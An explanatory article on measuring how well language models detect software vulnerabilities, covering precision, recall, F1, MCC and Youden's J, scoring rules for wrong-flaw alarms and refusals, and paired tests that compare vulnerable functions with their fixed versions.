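# Measuring how reliably language models detect vulnerabilities in code

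## What a vulnerability detector is asked and how its answers are counted

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that someone can exploit to do harm, such as reading or altering private data or stopping the program from working. People have long looked for such flaws by reading code, running it on strange inputs, and using static analysers, which search source code for dangerous patterns without running it. Large language models are now used for this too. *LLMs in Software Security* (Sheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) surveys 58 closely relevant studies, and about half of the research it covers deals with C and C++ code.

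A detector is a language model asked to judge whether code is vulnerable. It may work alone or inside an agent, which is software that lets the model open files and use tools. Its answers include false alarms and misses, and they can change when the user repeats the question. Scoring them requires an answer key (labels or known flaws to check each answer against) and a decision about which errors matter most.

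### Vulnerabilities, CVE and CWE

SQL injection is a convenient example, since it is both simple and common: it stands second in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025). SQL is the language in which programs send requests to databases. Suppose a shop's website looks up an item by the name a visitor has typed:

```python
# vulnerable: the visitor's text becomes part of the command
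db.execute("SELECT * FROM items WHERE name = '" + name + "'")

# fixed: the command and the text go to the database separately
db.execute("SELECT * FROM items WHERE name = ?", (name,))
```

A visitor who types `x' OR 'a'='a` into the vulnerable version closes the quotation early and adds a condition that is always true, so the database returns every item in the table. Even an ordinary search for O'Reilly breaks the query because the name contains an apostrophe. The fixed version uses a parameterized query, so the database treats whatever the visitor types as a name to look up, never as part of the command. MITRE's *CWE-89*, the catalogue entry for this flaw, lists parameterization as a remedy.

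The American organisation MITRE maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a list of kinds of mistake. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is a catalogue of individual cases, in which every publicly disclosed vulnerability can get its own identifier. According to MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, one CWE entry can apply to many CVE records. For example, SQL injection is CWE-89 wherever it occurs, while CVE-2021-44228 refers only to Log4Shell, a flaw that let attackers run their own code on other people's servers.

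Whether code is vulnerable depends on what can happen when it runs, so code that looks dangerous may be harmless. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) advise against recognising a vulnerability where there is no effect on security. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (Tal, Kloos and colleagues, 2026) includes a test program that builds an SQL command out of a visitor's text, as in the vulnerable line above, but its dummy database only prints the command and returns an empty list. SQL injection is therefore impossible, but the Claude models tested reported it in all 25 runs. The CVE rules also leave some questions to human judgment, such as whether an insecure default setting counts as a vulnerability, so some labels in an answer key rest on decisions that another expert might have made differently.

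### A verdict on one sample, or a list of findings

In the simpler of the two usual tasks, the detector receives one code sample, typically a function or a file, and classifies it as vulnerable or safe. *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (Lira, Fonseca and colleagues, 2026) used a typical prompt. The prompt described the model as a security code reviewer, asked it to explain where the flaw lay or why the code was secure, and required a closing line with 1 for vulnerable or 0 for safe. A program extracted the digit, and the study excluded replies in any other format from scoring.

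The sample may not contain enough code to show whether it is vulnerable. Lira and colleagues describe a flaw in libgit2, a C library for working with Git repositories. One function can set a pointer to NULL, so that it points at nothing, and still report success. A second function, in another file, calls the first and uses the pointer without checking it. The first function would be sound if its callers expected a NULL pointer. A detector that sees only that function cannot know whether they do, but it must still answer 1 or 0.

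A yes-or-no test also gives full credit for a right answer reached for the wrong reason. Tamberg and Bahsi (2024), in *Harnessing Large Language Models for Software Vulnerability Detection*, tried to address this by asking for the CWE type. They used 578 synthetic Java files, half of them vulnerable. On a vulnerable file, they credited a model only if it named the flaw deliberately planted in it, since such files may also contain accidental ones.

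The other task is an open-ended scan. The detector gets a whole project, without being told how many flaws to expect, and returns a list of findings, each giving the type and location of a reported flaw. Tal and colleagues gave their models ten small JavaScript projects and compared the lists with 44 reference findings from Snyk Code, a static analyser sold by the researchers' employer. They call the result a measure of agreement with Snyk Code, not of accuracy.

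After a scan, a grader (a person, a program or another model) has to decide which findings match the answer key, and the rules vary a lot:

- Tal and colleagues gave credit for the right type of flaw, wherever in the project the model placed it.
- Wu, Eykholt and colleagues (2026), in *The History Is the Detector*, required the right file and the right function. They checked their automatic grader against 63 decisions made by hand, and it agreed on 59.
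- For *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026), two researchers compared each report by hand with a published attack, looking for the same class of flaw, the same web address within the application and the same input parameter.
- In *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026), a wrong warning counts as a false alarm only if it involves a file already known to be vulnerable. Warnings about other files do not affect that precision figure at all.

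The same list of findings could get quite different scores under these rules, so a precision or recall figure from a scan means little without the rule used to calculate it.

A scan has no natural count of the items a detector correctly left unflagged, because the total depends on whether one counts lines, functions or files. Evaluators can therefore use measures that need this count only if they first fix a list of places to judge. The system that Wu and colleagues built at IBM Research produces such a list. It finds every place where the code matches one of its rules, filters out the plainly harmless ones, and asks a model about the rest. A scan of Pillow, a Python library for handling images, produced 8,115 yes-or-no questions, but nearly all of those places had no label to check the answers against.

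In both tasks, a model given the same prompt and code can answer differently each time. Wu and colleagues repeated the Pillow scan ten times without changing anything. Each run, meaning one complete pass over the same material, reported between 125 and 147 findings, but only 56 appeared in all ten. A table of right and wrong answers therefore records one run, and another run of the same detector may produce a different table.

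### The four counts

A hypothetical test set contains 1,000 functions, of which 100 are vulnerable and 900 are safe. In one run, a detector flags 80 of the vulnerable functions and 90 of the safe ones.

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | 80 true positives (TP) | 20 false negatives (FN) | 100 |
| Safe | 90 false positives (FP) | 810 true negatives (TN) | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

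"Positive" means that the detector called the sample vulnerable, and "true" means that its verdict matches the label. A false positive is a false alarm, and a false negative is a missed vulnerability. Statisticians call the full table a confusion matrix. Its row and column totals show that 10% of samples are vulnerable (the prevalence) and that the detector calls 17% vulnerable (the flag rate).

All the usual measures are arithmetic on these four counts, and most of them leave something out.

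| Measure | Formula | Value here | Counts it ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all samples | 89% | none |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 47% | FN, TN |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 80% | FP, TN |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | 90% | TP, FN |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 10% | TP, FN |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 59% | TN |
| Balanced accuracy | (recall + specificity) / 2 | 85% | none |
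| Youden's J | recall + specificity − 1 | 0.70 | none |
| Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) | (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)) | 0.56 | none |

### What the basic rates show

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right. Here it is 89%, slightly below the 90% that a program would score by clearing every function without reading it. Chicco and Jurman (2020) warn in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score* that when one class is much larger than the other, accuracy mostly reflects how the detector treats the larger class.

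Precision is the share of alarms that are real. Here 80 of the 170 alarms are real, so slightly more than half are false. Recall is the share of actual flaws that the detector catches, here 80 of 100. Recall is also called sensitivity or the true positive rate, but these names are not always used correctly. Sheng and colleagues describe precision as the "true positive rate", although the formula they print beside it is the correct one for precision. When comparing papers, it is safer to check the formulas than the names.

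Specificity is the share of safe functions that the detector clears, here 810 of 900. The false positive rate is the share it wrongly flags, 90 of 900, or 10%. Those 90 false alarms make up 53% of all alarms. The two percentages differ so much because safe functions outnumber vulnerable ones by nine to one in this test set. A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise a 10% false positive rate even when more than half of the alarms its customers see are false.

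### What the summary scores add and lose

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is equivalent to the formula in the table. A harmonic mean is closer to the smaller of its two inputs, so a detector cannot make up for poor precision by flagging more code. For inputs of 47% and 80%, F1 is 59%, while the ordinary average is about 64%.

The F1 formula does not include true negatives. If the test set gained 9,000 more safe functions and the detector correctly labeled all of them safe, accuracy would rise to 98.9% and specificity to 99.1%, but F1 would stay at 59%. *What the F-measure doesn't measure* (2015) traces the argument for this omission to information retrieval, the study of search engines, where the many irrelevant documents that a search correctly leaves out don't matter. The omission does little harm in an open-ended scan,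 which is similar to a search. It is harder to justify in the yes-or-no task, where recognizing safe code is half of the task.

Chicco and Jurman also point out that F1 changes when the positive and negative classes are swapped. If "safe" became the positive class in the invented example, precision would be 810 out of 830, recall would be 90%, and F1 would rise from 59% to 94%, even though every verdict stayed the same. An F1 score therefore needs to be reported with the class it treats as positive, which in vulnerability detection is normally the vulnerable one.

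Balanced accuracy and Youden's J both weight recall and specificity equally. Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*, show that the two carry the same information, since balanced accuracy is (J + 1) / 2. J is easier to interpret because its zero point corresponds to random flagging. A program that flags 30% of all functions at random will flag about 30% of the vulnerable ones and 30% of the safe ones, which makes its recall 0.3, its specificity 0.7 and its J zero. J is also zero for any other percentage, including 0 and 100. A J of 0.70 means the detector flags vulnerable functions at a rate 70 percentage points higher than safe ones.

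The Matthews correlation coefficient is the ordinary correlation between labels and verdicts, with both coded as ones and zeros. It runs from −1, for a detector that is always wrong, to +1, for one that is always right, and random guessing gives about 0. In the example, it is (80 × 810 − 90 × 20) / √(170 × 100 × 900 × 830) ≈ 63,000 / 112,690 ≈ 0.56. Chicco and Jurman recommend the coefficient over accuracy and F1 because it is high only when the detector does well on both classes and both kinds of verdict are mostly right.

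Chicco and colleagues give a formula that shows why MCC is lower than J here. MCC equals J × √(φ(1 − φ) / β(1 − β)), where φ is prevalence and β is the flag rate. In this case, MCC is 0.70 × √(0.09 / 0.1411). So MCC depends on the mix of samples as well as on the detector. Chicco and colleagues favour MCC, but they concede that it may be best to ignore both MCC and precision when the mix in a test set is arbitrary.

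No metric can make up for a test set without safe code. The test set of Lira and colleagues contained only vulnerable functions, so false positives could not occur. Precision was 1.0 by construction, as they note, and accuracy equalled recall. Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged 440 of 451 functions when it saw only the function's code, which gives an F1 of 0.988. A program that flagged every function would have scored 1.0. Specificity on such a test set is zero divided by zero, so balanced accuracy and J are undefined. The formula for MCC is undefined too, although Chicco and Jurman propose conventional values for such cases. The study shows how often the models flag vulnerable code, but not whether they would also flag safe code.

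### Four views of what to measure

Evaluators disagree about which of these numbers matter, mostly because they want different things from a detector. Many report a summary score, usually F1, on labelled code. Others test a detector on a vulnerable function and its fixed version to see whether it can recognize safe code. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reports that language models rarely judge both versions correctly on PrimeVul, a dataset with such pairs. People who have to work through the alarms tend to ask for precision measured with flaws as common as they are in real code. Some evaluators count confirmed discoveries. Wu and colleagues, for example, report 644 findings backed by evidence from a running program, such as a crash.

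## The case for precision, recall and F1 on labelled code

Most evaluations of vulnerability detectors report precision, recall and F1 on labelled code. *Direction for Detection* (2024), a survey of automated vulnerability detection, found that 68 of 87 articles used F1, more than used any other metric. Few of them used the Matthews correlation coefficient.

### Why F1 became the standard

When flaws are rare, a detector can get high accuracy, but not a high F1, by labelling all code safe. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Multi-Language Software Vulnerability Detection* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested five open models on Python, Java and JavaScript functions. Its Python test set has 2,037 vulnerable functions and 21,108 safe ones, so a detector that labelled them all safe would be 91% accurate but have an F1 of zero.

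Zhang and colleagues chose F1 as their main metric because they wanted a good score to require both high recall and high precision. Following *VulDeePecker* (2018), an early deep-learning detector, they reason that a detector is not useful if it misses many flaws and not usable if it raises many false alarms. Their Python results include both kinds of failure. The last column of the table below shows the ordinary average of precision and recall for comparison.

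| Model and method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Ordinary average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGemma, prompted without examples | 0.089 | 0.912 | 0.162 | 0.50 |
| CodeGemma, fine-tuned as a classifier | 0.308 | 0.014 | 0.026 | 0.16 |
| CodeQwen1.5, prompted with labelled examples | 0.120 | 0.582 | 0.200 | 0.35 |

The first detector caught 91% of the flaws, but its precision implies that it also flagged about 90% of the safe functions. It would rank first by the ordinary average of precision and recall. Its F1 is 0.162, which is lower than CodeQwen1.5's and the same as the score for flagging every function. The second detector found about 1 flaw in 70, and its F1 is close to zero. These models are small and well behind current ones, but the arithmetic is the same for any detector.

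F1 weights precision and recall equally. Evaluators who consider a miss worse than a false alarm can use the general form, Fβ = (β² + 1) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall), in which a β above 1 gives recall more weight. The detector in the earlier table of four counts has an F2 of 70% and an F1 of 59%.

A single number also makes it easier to compare papers. Forman and Scholz (2010), in *Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies*, point out that as systems grow more complex, researchers find it harder to rebuild each other's methods and rely more on published scores. *Leveraging Self-Paced Learning for Software Vulnerability Detection* (2025) treats F1 as the most critical metric because it is the most commonly used. Christen, Hand and Kirielle (2023), in *A Review of the F-Measure*, object to this kind of justification. Common use helps with comparison but is not evidence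 that the metric suits the task.

They also show that classifiers with very different error patterns can have the same F1. A classifier with 94% precision and 65% recall has an F1 of 77%, and so does one with 65% precision and 93% recall. A team with little time to check alarms would want the first, while a team that must avoid missing vulnerabilities would want the second. Christen and colleagues therefore advise always reporting precision and recall alongside F1.

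### Which class is positive

In the earlier example of 1,000 functions, F1 was 59% with the vulnerable class as positive and 94% with the safe class. Some papers combine the two classes, and there are several ways to do it. For the same 1,000 verdicts:

- The plain average of the two F1 scores, known as macro F1, is 76%.
- An average weighted by the number of samples in each class is 90%.
- F1 on counts pooled over both classes, known as micro F1, is 89%.

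The last figure is accuracy, the metric F1 was supposed to replace, because pooling both classes counts every wrong verdict as a false positive for one class and a false negative for the other. If a paper reports "F1" without saying which version it used, the score here could be anything from 59% to 94%.

### A right alarm for the wrong flaw

A detector may flag a vulnerable function for a reason that has nothing to do with its flaw. In an example from *Beyond True or False* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a call to the C function `strncpy` made the program read past the end of a buffer, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified a later call to `sprintf` as the flaw and described the use of `strncpy` as good practice. A developer who trusted the explanation would probably have left the bug in place. Across the ten models in the study, 30.3% of correct verdicts rested on flawed reasoning.

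Evaluators score such answers in different ways:

- **Full credit.** *How Code Representation Shapes False-Positive Dynamics in Cross-Language LLM Vulnerability Detection* (2026) counts any report of a flaw as a positive verdict, whatever CWE type the model names.
- **A miss.** Lu and colleagues count a vulnerable sample as a false negative if the model's stated cause does not match the answer key.
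- **A miss, with a lenient rule for safe files.** Tamberg and Bahsi, who credited only the planted flaw, counted a false alarm on a safe file only if the model reported the type of flaw that the file was written to test.
- **A miss and a false alarm.** Sun, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM4Vuln*, reason that such an answer reports a flaw that does not exist and also fails to report the one that does. They put these answers, written FPₜ, into both denominators:

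```
precision = TP / (TP + FP + FPₜ)
recall    = TP / (TP + FN + FPₜ)
```

A hypothetical example shows how much the rule matters. A test set has 100 vulnerable files and 100 safe ones. A detector flags 80 of the vulnerable files, 60 for the right flaw and 20 for a wrong one. It also flags 30 safe files, 10 of them for the type of flaw each was written to test.

| Rule for the 20 wrong-flaw alarms | Precision | Recall | F1 |
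|---|---|---|---|
| Full credit | 73% | 80% | 76% |
| Miss, with the lenient rule for safe files | 86% | 60% | 71% |
| Miss | 67% | 60% | 63% |
| Miss and false alarm | 55% | 60% | 57% |

Counting the 20 answers only as false alarms would give 55% precision, 75% recall and an F1 of 63%, the same F1 as counting them only as misses.

The double penalty most closely reflects the developer's situation, with a useless report to read and a flaw still in the code. It is too harsh if the answer key is incomplete, because the reported flaw may be real but missing from the key. Full credit makes sense only if the detector's job is to pick out files for a person to examine.

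Evaluators must also decide how closely a report must match the answer key. Tamberg and Bahsi accepted the direct parent or child of the expected CWE entry, except for the broadest parents. The parent of "NULL pointer dereference", for example, is "improper adherence to coding standards", which covers too much to count as a diagnosis. Even a report that gives the right type and function can describe the wrong flaw. Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ChainVul*, describe a C function with two null-pointer flaws, only one of which is in the answer key. A report of the other would pass most checks. They recorded the chain of statements and conditions behind each flaw, and found that matching reports against this chain made the scoring about 30% more accurate.

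Stricter rules need a more capable grader, and the grader's mistakes affect the score. *LLM4Vuln* used GPT-4.1 to read the models' answers and checked 100 cases per language by hand. GPT-4.1 extracted the right yes-or-no verdict in all of them. Its decisions on whether the flaw type matched were right in 98% of cases for Java and 97% for C and C++, but only 81% for Solidity, a language for blockchain programs.

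### Refusals and unreadable answers

A model may refuse to answer, or its reply may be in a form that the scoring program cannot read. Lira and colleagues excluded unreadable replies. When the prompt contained only the function's code, they scored 451 vulnerable functions for Claude Haiku 4.5 but 408 for Gemini 3 Flash, most likely because of these exclusions. Gemini flagged 402 of its 408, a recall of 98.5%, compared with 97.6% for Haiku. If the 43 functions missing from Gemini's total were counted as misses, its recall would be 89.1%, lower than Haiku's.

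Evaluators can also treat an unusable reply as a "safe" verdict. This suits an automated system that acts only on alarms, since a refusal then has the same effect as clearing the code. The reply counts as a miss if the code is vulnerable. If the code is safe, it counts as a true negative even though the detector gave no usable verdict, which raises specificity but does not change F1. Another option is to try to recover the verdict, as *LLM4Vuln* did when it used GPT-4.1 to interpret free-text answers, but this cannot help with a real refusal. Readers can recalculate the scores under another rule if the paper reports the number of unusable replies separately for vulnerable and safe samples.

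### When the detector flags nothing

Precision is undefined for a detector that raises no alarms, because the formula becomes zero divided by zero. Christen and colleagues set it to zero for convenience. F1 can be calculated directly from the counts without this convention, and it is zero as long as the test set contains at least one flaw.

A reported precision of zero can mean either that a model flagged nothing or that all its alarms were false. Both models would be useless, but only the second would waste people's time. In the Python results of Zhang and colleagues, all five models scored 0.0 on precision, recall and F1 after one kind of fine-tuning, and the raw counts would show which case applied to each model.

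F1 is undefined if there are no flaws and no alarms, even though every verdict is then correct. This can easily happen when evaluators score small projects one by one. Forman and Scholz show that skipping undefined cases can inflate the result. They used cross-validation, which splits the data into parts and tests a model on each part after training it on the others. In one of their examples, the classifier flagged nothing in one of four parts, although that part contained four positives. The average F1 was 67% when that part was scored as zero and 89% when it was left out.

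### Averaging over runs and flaw types

There are also several ways to combine results from repeated runs. Suppose a detector runs twice on code that contains 10 flaws. It finds 8 each time, but raises 2 false alarms in the first run and 22 in the second.

| | TP | FP | FN | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Run 2 | 8 | 22 | 2 | 27% | 80% | 40% |
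| Pooled counts | 16 | 24 | 4 | 40% | 80% | 53% |

The mean of the two F1 scores is 60%, and F1 on the pooled counts is 53%. Averaging precision and recall first, then calculating F1 from those averages, gives 64%. The results differ because averaging weights the two runs equally, while pooling gives more weight to the second run, which produced three times as many alarms.

Forman and Scholz found a similar spread in real data. They tested a text classifier on four parts with 15 positives among about 1,500 documents. Its F1 was 58% when they pooled the counts, 69% when they averaged the F1 scores, and 73% when they calculated F1 from average precision and recall. They then simulated cross-validation a million times with classifiers whose true F1 they had fixed. Pooling was almost unbiased, while the other methods were less reliable, especially when positives were rare. Forman and Scholz therefore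 recommend pooling.

Their advice does not directly apply to repeated runs. Cross-validation divides the dataset into parts with different samples and aims to estimate one score for the whole dataset. Repeated runs cover the same samples, and a user who plans to run the detector once may reasonably want to know the average F1 across runs. Christen and colleagues report a more basic objection, that an average of F1 scores has no clear meaning because F1 is not itself a proportion of anything. An average of recall scores, by contrast, is still a recall. Publishing the counts for each run lets readers use whichever method they prefer.

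When a test set contains several types of flaw, the overall F1 depends on how the results are averaged. Suppose a test set has 90 SQL injections and 10 flaws of a rarer type. The detector finds 81 of the injections with 9 false alarms, for an F1 of 90%, and 2 of the rarer flaws with 8 false alarms, for an F1 of 20%. The plain average is 55%, while pooling the counts gives 83%. The pooled figure describes performance on this particular mix of flaws, while the plain average shows more clearly that the detector is bad at one type. In *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (2026), where models had to identify signs of malicious behaviour, F1 was 0.48 when weighted by how often each sign occurred and 0.35 as a plain average.

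### A test set with only vulnerable code

The test set of Lira and colleagues contains only vulnerable functions, so precision is fixed at 1.0 and F1 depends on recall alone, as 2 × recall / (1 + recall). F1 is therefore higher than recall unless recall is 0 or 1. GPT-4.1 Mini flagged 128 of the 237 functions when it was also given the functions they call, which gives a recall of 0.54 and an F1 of 0.70.

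The study's main finding is also hard to interpret because the test set contains no safe code. GPT-4.1 Mini's recall on C functions fell from 76% to 51% when the prompt included the functions they call. The researchers suggest that the extra code acted as noise, but the model may simply have become more reluctant to flag anything, in which case it would also have raised fewer false alarms on safe code. The researchers warn against extending their results to test sets that include safe functions.

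*CyberLLM* (2026), a system for finding flaws in car software, comes close to the same limit. Its test had 47 labelled flaws in nine modules, plus two clean files. Only findings in the clean files counted as false positives, so any false alarms in the nine vulnerable modules had no effect on the score. The system reported nothing in the clean files, which gave it a precision of 1.000, and it found 33 of the 47 flaws, for an F1 of about 0.83.

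### The objection that F1 ignores cleared code

The main objection to F1 is that it does not count safe code that the detector correctly clears. *Learning from What We Know* (2020), a study of vulnerability prediction, therefore adds the Matthews correlation coefficient, since only 3% of the components in its Linux kernel data are vulnerable. Christen and colleagues illustrate the problem with two classifiers, each classifying 1,000 objects, 700 of them negative. One correctly clears 600 of the negatives and the other 688, but both have an F1 of 77% because the first finds more of the positives.

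Defenders of F1 can reply that every safe function a detector wrongly flags already lowers precision, and therefore F1. In the example, precision is 71% for the first classifier and 94% for the second, so anyone who reads precision alongside F1 can see the difference.

The reply works for detectors tested on the same samples. The number of safe samples is then fixed, so the number of false positives also determines the number of true negatives. The reply is weaker across different test sets, because the penalty for false positives depends on how much safe code the evaluators included. A detector that wrongly flags 10% of safe functions produces 10 false positives on 100 safe functions and 1,000 on 10,000. If both sets contained the same vulnerable functions, its F1 would be much lower on the larger set, even though the detector behaved the same way. Many papers use different test sets, which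 limits the argument that F1 lets readers compare their results.

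## The case for testing whether a detector clears the fixed version

F1 depends on both how much safe code a test set contains and what kind. In most labelled sets, the safe functions come from different files or projects than the vulnerable ones and do different jobs, so a detector can often separate the two groups without recognizing any flaw. If most of the vulnerable functions handle network packets, for instance, a detector will score decently by flagging everything that looks like packet handling. Risse, Liu and Böhme found in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (2024) that word counts alone were enough to get high scores on popular datasets.

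Using the fixed version of each vulnerable function as the safe code removes most of these shortcuts, because the two versions have the same purpose, the same names and mostly the same lines. In the earlier shop example, both versions look up an item by the visitor's text, and only the parameterized query makes the fixed one safe. A detector that flags any SQL near a visitor's text will flag both.

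### From patched code to the paired test

In *LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)*, Ullah, Han and colleagues (2023) tested eight models, including GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2, on 228 pieces of code. Their test suite, SecLLMHolmes, has 48 hand-written programs, 30 real-world cases and 150 altered copies. The hand-written programs cover eight CWE types, each with three vulnerable programs of increasing difficulty and a patched version of each program.

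All eight models had high false positive rates and flagged patched code as still vulnerable. Each also changed its answer between runs on at least one test. Renaming functions or variables, or adding library functions, could make even GPT-4 and PaLM 2 answer wrongly in 17% to 26% of cases, which suggests that their answers depended partly on surface wording. Risse and Böhme's *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection* reports a similar failure in other machine-learning detectors, which could judge single functions with up to 70% accuracy but could not tell vulnerable functions from patched ones.

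*Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (2024) made this comparison a standard test by introducing PrimeVul, a dataset of C and C++ functions from open-source projects. Its test set has 435 pairs, each made up of a vulnerable function and the same function after its fix, with at least 80% of their text in common. The detector normally judges the two versions separately, without knowing that they belong together. There are four possible outcomes:

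| Outcome | Vulnerable version | Fixed version |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | flagged | cleared |
| Both flagged | flagged | flagged |
| Both cleared | cleared | cleared |
| Reversed | cleared | flagged |

The main score, pair-correct, is the share of pairs with the first outcome. GPT-4 reached 12.94% when prompted to reason step by step. The PrimeVul paper calls this "no better than a random guess", and the security company ZeroPath later called it worse than flipping a coin. A coin is a poor baseline, however, even though it would get 25% of pairs right.

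### What random flagging would score

Suppose a detector ignores the code and flags every sample with the same probability p. As in the earlier example of random flagging, it will flag the same share of vulnerable and safe samples. Recall is therefore p, and precision equals the prevalence, π, because the flagged samples have the same mix as the test set. Together they give:

```
F1 = 2πp / (π + p)
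```

A detector that cannot tell vulnerable code from safe code gets a higher F1 the more samples it flags, whatever proportion of them are vulnerable, so it scores best by flagging everything. When each vulnerable sample is paired with its fixed version, half the samples are vulnerable, and flagging everything gives an F1 of 0.67. Fang, Ding and colleagues (2026) point out in *AEGIS* that the false positive rate would then be 100%.

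The random detector flags each version of a function independently with probability p, so it flags both with probability p² and clears both with probability (1 − p)². It gets a pair right, flagging the vulnerable version and clearing the fixed one, with probability p(1 − p), and it reverses the pair with the same probability.

| p | F1 | Correct | Both flagged | Both cleared | Reversed | Net score |
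|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 0.67 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The coin gets 25% of pairs right, but it also reverses 25%, flagging the fixed version and clearing the vulnerable one. A detector that often gives both versions the same answer can get fewer pairs right than the coin and still be better at telling them apart, because it also reverses fewer. The net score accounts for this by subtracting the share of reversed pairs from the share of correct ones. It is zero for a detector that flags at random, whatever its flagging rate.

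The net score is also Youden's J, which is recall minus the false positive rate, with the fixed versions as the safe code. Recall on a set of pairs is the share of correct pairs plus the share with both versions flagged. The false positive rate is the share with both flagged plus the share reversed. Subtracting the false positive rate from recall cancels the both-flagged pairs and leaves the share correct minus the share reversed, which is the net score. Readers can therefore calculate the net score from these two rates when a paper doesn't report it.

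### High F1 from flagging both versions

Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, calculated F1 and the pair scores from the same model outputs. They tested seven models through their developers' or hosts' interfaces on six sets of pairs: PrimeVul, SecLLMHolmes, three other public sets and a pool of 5,705 pairs they assembled themselves. They used 200 pairs from each of the larger public sets, all 33 from SecLLMHolmes and 1,000 from the pool. They also ran 61 open models of 1.5 billion to 36 billion parameters on the same 1,000 pairs. Each model judged each function three times, and they used the majority verdict.

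The results for five of the seven models on the 1,000 pairs show how far the scores can diverge:

| Model | F1 | Correct | Both flagged | Both cleared | Reversed | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.672 | 0.111 | 0.819 | 0.051 | 0.019 | 0.092 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.667 | 0.254 | 0.530 | 0.179 | 0.037 | 0.217 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.628 | 0.177 | 0.533 | 0.271 | 0.019 | 0.158 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.590 | 0.207 | 0.443 | 0.237 | 0.112 | 0.095 |
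| Qwen3-Coder | 0.524 | 0.102 | 0.411 | 0.453 | 0.034 | 0.068 |

GPT-5.2 has the highest F1, but it is only 0.005 above what a detector would score by flagging every function. GPT-5.2 flagged 93% of the vulnerable functions and 84% of the fixed ones. Opus 4.8 flagged 71% of the vulnerable functions and 55% of the fixed ones. It missed more flaws and had a lower F1, but it was better at telling the two versions apart. Grok 4.3 has almost the same F1 as GPT-5.2 and more than twice as many correct pairs.

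This pattern held across all 42 combinations of model and test set. F1 had a rank correlation of +0.86 with the share of pairs in which the model flagged both versions. Its correlation with pair-correct was +0.16, with a 95% interval from −0.16 to +0.46, so the two may be unrelated. Pair-correct never exceeded 0.25.

Pair-correct can also mislead when reported alone. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got more pairs right than Opus 4.8, but it reversed 11% of pairs, while Opus reversed only 2%. Opus has the higher net score.

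For 37 of the 68 models, the net score was too close to zero to rule out random flagging. These models flagged anywhere from 3% to 100% of functions, and their F1 scores varied accordingly. OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B flagged 3% and had an F1 of 0.06, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct flagged 95% and had an F1 of 0.66, though neither measurably distinguished flawed functions from their fixed versions. Another 30 models had net scores clearly above zero, but none exceeded 0.22. The remaining model was slightly worse than random.

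In 64 of 68 cases, the models differed from the random detector by giving the two versions the same answer more often than independent guesses would. Cichoń and Dmitruk conclude that the text common to both versions determines the verdict. That would happen if, for example, a model reacted to a risky memory operation that the fix left in place and ignored the check that the fix added.

### How much the scoring procedure matters

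Some of the gap between published results could come from how researchers read the models' answers or how much text they let the models write. Cichoń and Dmitruk varied both. They normally used a program to find a required verdict line, and they compared it with three language models that judged the verdict from the full answer. Switching to one of these graders changed pair-correct by a median of 0.001. The change was large only for models that left out the verdict line or contradicted it in the text. One model with its refusals removed wrote "vulnerable" in almost every verdict line but often contradicted that verdict in its analysis. Grading its full answers raised its pair-correct from 0.006 to between 0.16 and 0.18.

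The output limit mattered mostly because a model could run out of tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) before giving a verdict. PrimeVul's released settings allow 1,024 tokens. At that limit, GPT-5.2 gave no verdict in 19.3% of its answers. The share fell to 0.6% at 4,096 tokens and to zero at 32,768. On 90 pairs tested at both 1,024 and 32,768 tokens, the larger limit raised pair-correct by only 0.022, with an interval that includes zero.

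The choice of model mattered more, changing pair-correct by 0.07 to 0.18 within a single test set. But 200 pairs are too few to distinguish models with similar scores, and the researchers treat a difference of 0.03 as noise. They also used only one prompt and only C and C++ code. Most of their pairs were public before the models came out, so the models may have seen some in training.

### A signal that the verdicts do not reflect

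Low pair scores could mean that the text of a function does not contain enough information. To check, Cichoń and Dmitruk trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that works on the numbers a language model computes while processing text. The probe had to pick out the vulnerable version of each pair, which is easier than the normal test because it only requires ranking the two versions.

Length was a confounder because fixes usually add code, and the fixed version was longer in 87.5% of pairs. On 564 pairs of nearly equal length, the probe still ranked a median of 78% correctly across 67 models, while a classifier based on word frequencies ranked 64% correctly. For six of the models, the model's own verdicts were also scored as rankings, over all 1,000 pairs, and were right 50% to 57% of the time.

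So the function text carries some usable information that the verdicts don't reflect, but it may not be information about the vulnerabilities themselves. On 125 pairs where the fix made the function shorter, the probe's median fell to 55%, close to chance. The probe seems to have learned what added code in a fix tends to look like. The experiment did not test whether the models use this information when they produce a verdict.

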